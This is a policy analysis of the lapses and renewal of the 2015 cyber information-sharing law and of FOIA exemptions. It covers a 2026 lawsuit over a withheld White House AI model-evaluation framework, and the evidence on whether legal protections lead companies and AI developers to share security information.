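The Act expired on September 30, 2025, the date Congress had originally set, and stayed out of force through much of that fall's government shutdown. A temporary extension in late 2025 revived it through January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Hunton. It then lapsed again for a few days. On February 3, President Trump signed a spending law that extended it to September 30, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The definitions and protections did not change.

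Congress avoided a third lapse in September when a short-term funding package became law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that the package would move the Act's expiry date to December 11.

Under the U.S. Code, the Act continues to protect information that a company shared under it before it expired. If the developer shared its intrusion log on December 10 and the Act expired the next day, an agency would still have to withhold the indicators in the log years later. A second log shared on December 12 would have only the protection of other laws. The developer also could not safely assume that the Act covered a new, post-expiry conversation about the first log.

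Whether information shared during a lapse is protected depends on how Congress ends the lapse. The February law was retroactive to September 30, 2025. As amended, the U.S. Code's *Effective period* section treats the Act as continuously in force from December 18, 2015, so a log that a company shared in October 2025 probably has protection now. But the company could not have counted on that when it shared the log. If an agency had released the log during the lapse, a later law could not have undone the disclosure.

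### The dispute over a longer renewal

The House has passed a longer extension of the Act, through 2035, in Section 1706 of its annual defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The section would also define artificial intelligence, update the government's sharing procedures and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. Defining AI would not by itself bring model evaluations under the Act, since protection would still depend on what counts as an indicator or a defensive measure.

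Riley reported in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. The Senate's version does not include the extension, and it stalled on July 14 when Democrats blocked debate because of military action involving Iran and the bill's cost.

The main opponent of a simple renewal is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He considers the agency CISA's past work on disinformation a threat to free speech, and his complaint is not about the secrecy of cyber threat indicators.

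Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that senior cyber officials in the Trump administration want a straightforward extension. The administration says it has already cracked down on the work Paul objects to. The Biden administration had denied that this work restricted speech and said the work had ended anyway. Starks noted that a change in committee leadership could alter the outlook in 2027, but that would be too late for the December deadline.

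As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not decided whether to renew the Act. The day before, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had taken the first procedural step toward a package that would fund the government and might include the defense bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that negotiations were continuing and that the text might come out over the weekend. Until the text came out, companies could not know whether the package would renew the Act for ten years, for a few months or not at all.

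### Gold Eagle

Business groups arguing for the Act's renewal often cite Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for software flaws that AI can find. Through it, companies, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies work together to detect and patch flaws quickly. In a July 2026 letter to House leaders, quoted by Federal News Network, industry associations wrote that the program would be "fundamentally at risk" if the Act lapsed. They added that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

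Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in software that water utilities use. The developer may need to tell Treasury, the software's maker, the utilities and perhaps a rival developer whose model could check the repair. The Act treats the report of the flaw as an indicator and the repair as a defensive measure. It authorizes all this sharing despite other laws, protects exchanges between rivals from antitrust claims, and requires agencies to withhold the list of unpatched flaws from anyone who requests it.

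The associations want the Act renewed, so they have a reason to emphasize what would go wrong without it. Other laws could replace some of its protections. Information about a flaw in a water utility's software would probably qualify for PCII protection, and FOIA's Exemption 4 might cover some reports. But neither would protect competitors from antitrust claims when they share findings, or a developer from being sued by a software maker for telling others about a flaw. The letter's argument is therefore more convincing about sharing between companies than about FOIA.

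Even with the Act in force, a company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle by emailing Treasury directly may not get protection from lawsuits, because the Act normally requires companies to use Homeland Security's system. Treasury could solve this by taking reports through that system. The President could also designate Treasury to run a second system after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The Act bars only the Defense Department, including the NSA, from being designated.

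## How have these laws been applied to AI developers' records?

The clearest example so far is a lawsuit over the government's rules for reviewing new AI models. On October 30, 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found about those rules. It cited four FOIA exemptions and relied on the 2015 Act for one of them. No court is known to have ruled on the refusal. None of the records appears to describe how a developer guards its model weights, so the case mainly tests how broadly these laws apply.

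### How the government gets access to models

Agencies have two main ways to test a developer's models, both formally voluntary. One is through agreements between CAISI and individual companies. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated existing agreements and signed new ones.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created the other route. According to the text in the Federal Register, the NSA director uses classified tests to decide when a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". CAISI has a small role, because the order only requires agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the institute that houses CAISI.

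Section 3 also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies as covered and give the government early access to it. The developer can also help choose "trusted partners", the organizations that get to use the model before its general release. The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access to models, but not for the choice of partners. This matters because most of the withheld records concern partners.

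Developers may not really be free to decline the review. The White House considered a 90-day review before settling on 30 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, which warned that companies that stay out may face national security scrutiny and harm to their reputations. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's two most advanced models went offline worldwide. The bureau did not lift the last controls until June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

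The episode shows that the department that houses CAISI can also shut down a developer's product within hours. A developer would probably consider that when deciding what to tell CAISI. The bureau relied on export-control law, so the episode doesn't show what happens to a company that refuses a review.

Both routes exist to test models. Section 3 doesn't direct any agency to examine how well developers protect their weights, and little is publicly known about such examinations beyond the Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic. Reviews under the framework could still produce some records on the subject, because the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment where each access is logged. An agency that checked those arrangements could end up with a description of a developer's defenses.

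Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies signed a White House accord in September built around independent audits and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year. The public could request the auditor's findings under FOIA only if an agency obtained a copy.

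### A framework that officials finished but did not publish

On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that its AI framework was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

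The White House's more substantial argument, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, is that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This is a good reason to withhold the tests but a weaker one to withhold the framework, because the order calls for a classified testing process without describing the framework as classified.

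Some companies learned more about the framework than the public did. The day after the announcement, officials previewed it for executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. People briefed on White House meetings then described parts of it to the news outlet Axios, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarizes their accounts. The framework covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it apparently defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model, and the developer's employees have restricted access to it during the review.

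In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They conceded in their letter that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). FOIA would normally lead to the same compromise, because it requires agencies to release the parts of a record that can reasonably be separated from the exempt parts.

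### The request and the refusal

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often uses FOIA to investigate the executive branch, had already requested the framework on August 7. It sent the same request to ONCD, the White House science office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury, asking for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the program. It also asked for the same information about Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The group said it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

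ONCD answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records. The group sued all four agencies on September 1. It asked the judge to order them to finish searching by September 15 and, by September 30, to hand over the records and a Vaughn index of anything they withheld.

The group chose that last date because the 2015 Act was due to expire then. Protect Democracy argued that Congress and the public should see how Gold Eagle worked before Congress decided whether to renew the Act. Congress passed its short extension without that information.

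The parties had by then reached an agreement. In a joint report to the court on September 15, the group narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for taking part in Gold Eagle;
- the documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for both programs.

ONCD replied for all four agencies on October 30. The agencies withheld all 60 pages they had found and claimed they could not reasonably separate out anything for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI, describes the letter and the index that came with it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* separately reports that the administration declined to produce key documents.

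| Records withheld | Length and date | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages, July 31, 2026 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute) and 5 (internal memos) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 pages, May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| Emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before release | 28 records, 46 pages, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

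The first message about trusted partners in the index is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules. They were still clearing partners in mid-September, after the group had sued.

### Is the framework really classified?

The group has good reason to doubt that anyone properly classified the framework, as Exemption 1 requires. The August official had called it unclassified, and the administration then previewed it for company executives. Under President Obama's order on classification, a person normally needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before seeing classified information. If executives without clearances read the text, either nobody had classified it or officials broke those rules.

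Some of those executives may have had clearances, or officials may have described the framework without showing anyone the document. The agencies could also argue that an anonymous remark to reporters does not settle a document's legal status. Officials may have classified the framework after the request arrived, which Obama's order allows under stricter conditions. The group should therefore ask who classified it and whether they did so before or after August 7.

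ONCD should also be asked which classification level applies. It wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Obama's classification order has three levels, for information whose release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. ONCD's wording doesn't exactly match any of them. This may only be careless drafting, but a judge could reasonably want it clarified.

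The government's best argument for withholding the seven pages is the risk of theft. For up to 30 days, a model that is unusually good at hacking sits in an environment that officials from several agencies can access. If the pages reveal where that environment is, who can enter it and how the government checks for intruders, officials could truthfully say that releasing them would help a foreign intelligence service steal the model, and a judge would probably defer to them.

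That argument doesn't explain why the agencies withheld every line. The published order already states that the review lasts up to 30 days, that developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and that the two sides choose partners together. Officials can't credibly claim that repeating those facts would damage national security. The rules developers must follow also seem easier to separate from the security details than the agencies claim. The claim that none of the framework can be released is the weakest part of their case, unless the framework is much more technical than the leaks suggest.

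### Can the 2015 Act cover a document the government wrote?

For Exemption 3, ONCD relied on the 2015 Act, which requires agencies to withhold cyber threat indicators and defensive measures "shared with" the federal government. The framework appears to have gone the other way, because agencies wrote it and presented it to companies. The Act authorizes the government to share information with companies, but its withholding clause covers only what the government receives.

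The Act's exemption from state records laws supports this reading. That exemption covers indicators "shared by or with" a state or local government, while the federal clause omits "by", and a judge would normally assume that Congress left the word out on purpose.

The agencies' best reply is that they didn't write the framework alone, since the order told them to design it "with AI developers". A developer may have contributed a description of how it isolates a powerful model or logs access to it. That description could count as a defensive measure because it describes a procedure for protecting a computer system. If so, it would stay protected after an official copied it into the framework. The agencies would have to show which passages came from a company and that the company shared them for a cybersecurity purpose.

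Even then, the Act would protect only those passages. A rule stating that the framework covers closed-source models doesn't describe an attack or a vulnerability, and it doesn't protect any computer. The same is true of a rule about which officials take part in a review.

The August remark also fits poorly with this claim, because the official spoke as if the White House could publish the framework but preferred not to. The 2015 Act gives agencies no such choice. If it covered the whole framework, even a later administration that wanted to release it in response to a FOIA request would have to refuse. That result would suit the agencies in this case, but they surely would not want it for every cybersecurity policy they write.

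Expiry is not a problem for the agencies, because all 30 records date from a period when the Act was in force.

### Is the framework an internal memo?

Exemption 5 is a poor fit for a finished policy that officials have shown to outsiders. The White House announced in August that the framework was done, so the privilege for deliberations should no longer apply. Agencies often consider changing their current rules, so the framework isn't a draft just because officials were still thinking about adding open models, as the agencies could argue. Officials also kept approving trusted partners for weeks after the framework's date, which suggests that they had started to use it.

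ONCD's letter also cited the presidential communications privilege, which is harder to defeat. It protects the confidential exchanges through which the President and close advisers make decisions, and it can cover final documents as well as drafts. The order involved the White House chief of staff and other senior advisers in the framework's design. If the seven pages went to the President for approval, the agencies could argue that the pages record advice to him.

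A 2013 decision helps the group. A judge in Washington ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive on global development. The White House had circulated it widely within the government as policy for agencies to carry out, and the judge did not think the privilege was meant to hide such rules. A framework that companies outside the government are supposed to follow looks even less like private advice. The decision doesn't bind other judges, though, and it would not help if the framework is properly classified.

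### The trusted partners

The agencies have a better case for withholding the 28 records about trusted partners, at least for the partners' names. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies said they withheld the records because the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. A customer list is a standard example of commercial information. Rivals could use it to approach the same customers or to work out which industries a developer is targeting, so the agencies should be able to show harm.

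The group can argue that clearing a company to use a dangerous model early is the government's own act, like the Federal Reserve's emergency loans in *Bloomberg*. But this lawsuit is in Washington, D.C., where the judge must follow *Flyers Rights*, the 737 MAX case, and ask whether release would reveal what the developer confidentially told the agency. If the government only approved some of the names on a developer's list, releasing those names would still reveal the developer's customers.

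The result could differ from one partner to another. The order describes early access as a way to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so officials might have proposed a hospital or a utility that had never bought anything from the developer. That name would not come from a customer list, and the Exemption 4 claim would fail for it unless the developer had supplied it another way. The claim would also fail for a partner whose role the developer had already announced. The agencies would have to compare the lists with the emails name by name, and the index as described doesn't show whether they did.

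The agencies would also need to show that the developers kept these lists private. The order's promise of confidentiality doesn't clearly cover the lists, because it applies to the government's access to models. The framework may contain a broader promise, but the public can't check while the agencies withhold it. The agencies may not need a promise, since the Justice Department's guidance doesn't require one.

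Exemption 3 adds little to the case for withholding customers' names, because a name doesn't describe a threat or a flaw. A bank's name isn't a defensive measure either, though the agencies could argue that giving the bank early access to a model is one, since the bank can use the model to find weaknesses in its own software. If that argument extended to names, an agency could use the 2015 Act to hide the identity of anyone it helped with cybersecurity, although the Act doesn't mention identities.

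Exemption 1 is a more serious obstacle. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of partners to learn which organizations can use a restricted model, then attack the one with the weakest security. That danger exists whether or not the names are commercially sensitive. But the government sent these names to developers, mostly by email, and ordinary email is not approved for classified information. A judge could ask whether the messages carried classification markings and whether they went over a secure system.

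The agencies will have trouble justifying withholding the rest of the 46 pages, whether or not they can withhold the names. With the names blacked out, the messages might still show how many partners each developer had, what conditions those partners accepted and how officials chose them. Protect Democracy wants this information partly to find out whether favoritism affected who got access. As in Seife's case, the public interest does not override Exemption 4, but redacted emails could provide much of the answer without identifying anyone's customers.

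### The draft order and the missing records

The agencies are most likely to win on the draft executive order, which dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version. It contains discussion with the office that gives the executive branch legal advice, and Exemption 5 exists to protect that sort of discussion. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had recently abandoned an earlier version, with technology executives already gathered for the signing. Comparing the May draft with the published order would show what officials changed and perhaps what their lawyers worried about.

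The agencies offered this draft as their record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, although it predates the framework by more than two months and Gold Eagle's launch by seven weeks. It may show what lawyers thought about a plan, but not what authority officials relied on once the programs were running. The published order adds little, because its opening line refers only to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Protect Democracy contends that no statute expressly authorizes either program, and that the 2015 Act only protects companies that share information and doesn't authorize anyone to run a clearinghouse.

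The index also lists nothing described as terms for taking part in Gold Eagle, although the group specifically asked for them. Companies may take part without written terms, or the search may have missed some records, since agencies sometimes look only in the most obvious places. The group can ask the court to decide whether the search was adequate, and the agencies would then have to explain under oath which files they searched and how. Confirmation that no written terms exist would also be useful, because companies are giving Gold Eagle details of unpatched flaws.

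### What a ruling could settle

If the group continues its case, the agencies will have to defend their refusal in sworn statements. Only 60 pages are at issue, so the judge could also read them all in private fairly quickly. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the agencies' claims when it reported on them in November. No court has decided whether the framework is properly classified, whether a list of trusted partners counts as a developer's confidential information, or whether the 2015 Act can protect a policy the government wrote.

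The question about the 2015 Act matters most for a security assessment. In the invented file, the agency's report (d) and its verdict (e) are the government's own work, like the framework. If a judge agreed that the Act protects the whole framework, an agency could claim the same protection for its entire report, including the assessors' own discoveries, and perhaps for the verdict. If the judge disagreed, agencies would have to rely mainly on classification to keep a verdict secret.

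A ruling on the trusted partners could affect whether the fact that an assessment took place (f) can be kept secret. A developer's name on a list of assessed companies resembles a customer's name on a list of approved partners, because in both cases a company volunteered something and the government acted on it. A ruling that the approval is the government's own information would make it harder to hide who has been assessed.

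The lawsuit will not directly test how CAISI handles what developers give it, because the group sent its Commerce Department request to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Anyone seeking CAISI's test results or its correspondence with developers would have to file a new request.

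## Do legal protections make companies share more?

Supporters of these protections say that companies will tell the government more if they know it can't get out, and that everyone will be safer as a result. In *Critical Mass*, the D.C. Circuit accepted the first half of this as common sense. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Companies hold back security information because they fear what will happen if it gets out.
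2. A legal protection removes that fear.
3. Companies then share more.
4. The sharing improves security.

If any step fails, the public has lost access to the records for little or no benefit. Most of the evidence comes from people who wanted the protections or ran the programs, which makes it harder to judge.

### The dispute in 2002

When Congress debated the law behind the PCII program, hardly anyone denied that companies were nervous about sharing, but critics doubted that the companies had good reason to be. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, testified that supporters had not named one case in which an agency released voluntarily submitted information over a company's objection. Rena Steinzor, a law professor who testified for an environmental group, argued that FOIA already protected confidential business information. She thought broader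 secrecy would mostly help companies hide hazards and escape liability for them. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat who had backed a narrower compromise, called the final version the "most severe weakening" of FOIA in its 36-year history.

Industry groups replied that a company can't count on winning a FOIA dispute. Its lawyers have to advise it before it shares anything, without knowing who will request the record or how a judge will interpret "confidential". A single release could help a saboteur or a plaintiff, while the company loses very little by staying silent.

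That reply explains why a company might share nothing even if no agency had ever disclosed information shared in confidence. It also makes the argument hard to test, because it depends on lawyers' fears rather than on past events. It implies that a new statute will help only once companies believe the courts will enforce it.

### The first two years of the PCII program

The program opened in February 2004. By January 2006 it had received 289 submissions, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Information Sharing* (2006). The program had validated 266 of them, rejected 14 and was still considering eight, and one submitter had withdrawn. The office had also distributed about 4,000 brochures and trained some 760 people to handle the material, more than twice the number of submissions.

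Companies still worried that officials would store their information carelessly, release it by accident or use it against them in a later legal or regulatory case, although the statute was supposed to prevent all of this. No court had yet ruled on the statute, and the department had missed three of its own deadlines for issuing final rules. Companies also disliked having no say over which federal officials would see a submission.

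Much of companies' reluctance to share information had little to do with secrecy. The department had not told them what information it needed or how it would use it. A chemical industry representative told GAO that companies would be more likely to submit information if they knew how the government would use it. A council of industry information-sharing groups had earlier suggested that the greatest barriers might be practical and commercial, because companies can foresee the risks of sharing more easily than the benefits.

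In two cases, the protection does seem to have led to more sharing. Homeland Security's cyber officials said that infrastructure owners gave them information important to investigating an incident, and would not have done so without the law. A state told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that it would not share certain information unless the agency could protect it. FEMA asked the state to submit the information through the program, and then received it from the program office. The state's case is the better evidence because the state refused to share the information until it could get protection.

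Two cases don't show how often this happens. The review relied on documents and on interviews with officials, industry associations and public interest groups. It did not survey companies that stayed out of the program or count what companies had shared before it existed, so nobody can tell whether the 289 submissions were an increase. The program was also very new. GAO later recorded that the department had told companies what information the government needed, as GAO had recommended, but this doesn't show whether more companies then took part.

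### Automated Indicator Sharing

The 2015 Act has a longer record. It required Homeland Security to build a system for receiving cyber threat indicators, and in 2016 CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets computers at agencies and companies exchange them. The figures below come from a 2025 audit by the department's inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

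| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The Act was in force throughout these years, so a change in the law can't explain the rises and falls. The protections may have helped the service grow, but they weren't enough to keep participants in it.

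An earlier audit, published in 2024, found that volume collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* says the agency had unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system. Companies' legal fears had nothing to do with the collapse. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from a single cybersecurity platform that joined that March. Without its contributions, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million. Because these totals mainly reflect what two organizations did, they are weak evidence of how companies in general respond to legal protection.

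The number of participants is a somewhat better measure, though it includes organizations that receive indicators without contributing any. The 2024 audit blamed the decline partly on CISA's failure to recruit. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, the agency stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organization learned of it only through its own research.

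But the largest drop came before that pause, when the number of participants from outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 129 in 2021. The lack of a recruiting strategy in earlier years may have contributed, but the auditors' evidence on participants' motives is thin. For the 2025 audit, they contacted 135 participants and heard back from ten, all private organizations. The participants they interviewed called the service useful, but that doesn't explain why others had left.

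GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) was more positive, concluding that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing. It noted that companies previously had no readily available way to share threat information. The Act created the exchange as well as the legal protections, so it is difficult to credit the protections in particular. Companies might have joined a free, convenient service even without a FOIA exemption. The figures also leave out sharing by email, in written reports and in meetings, so a company that left the service may have kept sharing information with CISA in those ways.

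### What happened when the Act lapsed

The lapses of the 2015 Act seem to offer a chance to see what companies do without its protection. Before the first lapse, in fall 2025, some analysts and political staffers expected sharing to fall by 80 percent, according to *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin. CyberScoop reported a predicted drop of 80 to 90 percent, which it called "on the high side", and noted that some of the organizations giving warnings benefited from the law.

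Two weeks after the Act lapsed, industry sources said that companies were sharing information more slowly. While the Act was in force, a company's lawyers usually knew that it was sharing but did not review each item. After the lapse, they became more involved, according to Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025). The effect varied between large and small companies. CrowdStrike and Halcyon, which sell cybersecurity services, promised to keep sharing quickly.

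About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). Andersen wanted Congress to renew the law for ten years, so he had a reason to report any decline, but he also had a reason to report success because he credited it to CISA's reputation. He expected difficulties after the shutdown, once officials began longer conversations with technology suppliers.

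Both accounts can be true. An automated feed keeps running until someone turns it off, so the total could stay steady while lawyers delayed the unusual or embarrassing items. If Andersen was right, sharing did not collapse in the first month. But neither account included a count, and a steady total could hide the loss of the information that companies most fear disclosing.

Even an accurate count would have been hard to interpret, because companies did not lose all their protection when the Act lapsed. FOIA's Exemption 4 and the PCII program remained available, and Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, told clients that the Act's expiry did not necessarily rule out further sharing. Within days of the lapse, Senator Gary Peters had introduced a bill to protect companies retroactively, and Congress eventually granted that protection. A company that expected it could keep sharing much as before.

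At the same time, the shutdown interrupted CISA's funding, as Constangy's *When cyber threat sharing laws lapse* noted. Budget and staff cuts had already reduced the agency's contact with companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*. If sharing had fallen sharply, it would have been unclear whether companies feared lawsuits or had fewer officials to call. The second lapse, in early 2026, was an even weaker test because it lasted only a few days, which may be less time than a company needs for one legal review.

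The Act's most believable effect is that it speeds up sharing. Ari Schwartz, who leads an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, said that before 2015 legal reviews took so long that information was often out of date by the time it reached the government. Afterwards, companies reached agreements "mostly" in days, according to Inside Cybersecurity. The 35 business associations that asked Congress for a long renewal in November 2026 made a similar case, MeriTalk reported. Schwartz and the associations all want the law renewed, but their account fits what Axios heard during the lapse. Faster sharing could make the law matter even if companies would eventually share without it.

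A week's delay in sharing an attacker's internet address can make it useless to defenders. Delay matters much less for a security assessment, which may take weeks to arrange and which lawyers will negotiate anyway. A developer deciding whether to hand over its penetration test results cares more about who will read the list of flaws than about a slow review, so the best evidence for the 2015 Act doesn't apply very well to that decision.

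### Does the information improve security?

The information companies share is useful only if someone can act on it. By early 2006, Homeland Security had not used a single PCII submission to issue a warning, according to GAO. The National Security Agency had used one in a cyber investigation and thought it had some value, but it did not change the agency's conclusions. Homeland Security's intelligence analysts did not find the submissions essential, because the analysts worked on immediate threats and the submissions described weaknesses. FEMA made more use of the information it received, drawing on it to develop general advice on dam security for a workshop.

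Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing was still growing in 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information shared during that period. Most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A hospital that receives an internet address with no explanation can't tell whether it is dealing with a serious attacker or a false alarm, and blocking the address might cut off a legitimate supplier.

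CISA later added a score to help participants decide which indicators to use. According to the 2025 DHS OIG audit, CISA officials said that participants had more trouble finding indicators relevant to their own industry than dealing with the number of indicators. The conclusion that the 2015 Act helped was about the amount of sharing, and none of the figures in these reviews measures whether participants suffered fewer successful attacks.

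An assessment of an AI developer can improve security even if the assessor shares the findings only with the developer. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for a user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. An assessor who finds that a supplier can access the model weights could likewise help by telling the developer.

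After telling the government about a problem, the developer still has to fix it. If the repair is cheap, it has good reason to do so. If the repair would slow its research or delay a release, it may put the work off, and secrecy keeps customers and investors from pressuring it. The public might then be less safe with a candid but secret assessment than with a vaguer one whose result is public. That depends on whether someone in government can and will push the developer to act, which none of these programs guarantees.

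### Safety reports in aviation

American aviation has a much more successful system of protected reporting. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA started a voluntary reporting program in 1975, and NASA took over handling the reports the next year. Pilots, controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports.

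NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA does not use them to punish people unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. Many pilots therefore file reports to protect themselves from penalties.

The PCII program and the 2015 Act offer companies much less protection than pilots get, because neither protects a company from a regulator that finds the same facts independently. A developer would get something like a pilot's protection only if the government promised not to penalize it for a flaw it had reported promptly. That promise might well make developers more candid, but it would be hard to defend if the developer had ignored the flaw for a year and thieves had already used it to steal the model's weights.

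NASA also publishes many of the reports, so protecting pilots doesn't prevent the public from learning what goes wrong. This works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides who wrote a report. It would hide much less among a handful of leading AI developers. Their reports would also be more dangerous to publish, because an account of how a developer stores its model weights could help a thief, while a report about a confusing runway sign is of little use to an enemy.

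The aviation system's most transferable feature is that the people who receive reports are not the people who punish. NASA, which receives the reports, has no power over a pilot's license. CAISI doesn't regulate developers either, but it is in the same department as the officials who enforce export controls, so a developer might want to know who in the department could read its submission.

### Why AI developers cooperated

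In 2024, before Congress had written any protection for AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government test their models. They did not need a new statute to accept this kind of testing.

Existing law may already have been good enough. Since *Argus Leader*, a company that keeps information private and gets a government promise of confidentiality has had a strong claim under Exemption 4. Or the developers may have relied on their contracts. These explanations are hard to separate because a contract can't exempt a record from FOIA by itself, and the government's promise helps mainly because courts consider it under Exemption 4. A contract can also add terms that FOIA doesn't cover, such as which officials see the material and when they must delete it.

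The developers may also have cooperated because refusing looked worse. When they signed in 2024, an executive order from President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results and how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by the summer of 2026 developers had seen how quickly the Commerce Department could force Anthropic to take its models offline. That episode could easily affect what developers agree to now, though it came too late to explain the 2024 agreements.

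They also had commercial reasons. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a company that wants government customers has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with government testers. Companies also get free expert work from the testers, as OpenAI did when CAISI found the flaws in its agent. In the PCII program, by contrast, companies struggled to see what they would get in return.

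All of these explanations are plausible, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered. The agreements also cover less sensitive access than a security assessment would require, because someone who tests a model mostly sees its answers, perhaps with some safeguards switched off. A company could allow that and still refuse to hand over its network diagram or penetration test results. The Financial Times report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security levels suggests both have let somebody assess their security, but it doesn't reveal what the assessors saw or what the companies were promised.

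Developers have mostly asked the government for things other than legal protection for the information they share. When the White House requested comments on a national AI plan in February 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels for developers and intelligence agencies to share information about threats, and for faster security clearances for people in the industry. Relief from state laws would reduce a developer's legal burdens but would not keep its submissions confidential. Anthropic's channels would need confidentiality rules, but its aim was to exchange information in both directions.

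These requests are weak evidence that developers are satisfied with FOIA. The White House had asked about AI policy in general, and a company would probably save detailed confidentiality terms for a private negotiation. Executive Order 14409 promises such terms for access to models, which suggests that officials expected developers to care about them. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, argued that the government needs robust information sharing to keep up with AI models that can find software flaws, and that the 2015 Act is necessary to protect that sharing. The argument is much stronger for reports of flaws in other companies' software, which the Act plainly covers, than for a full assessment of a developer's own security.

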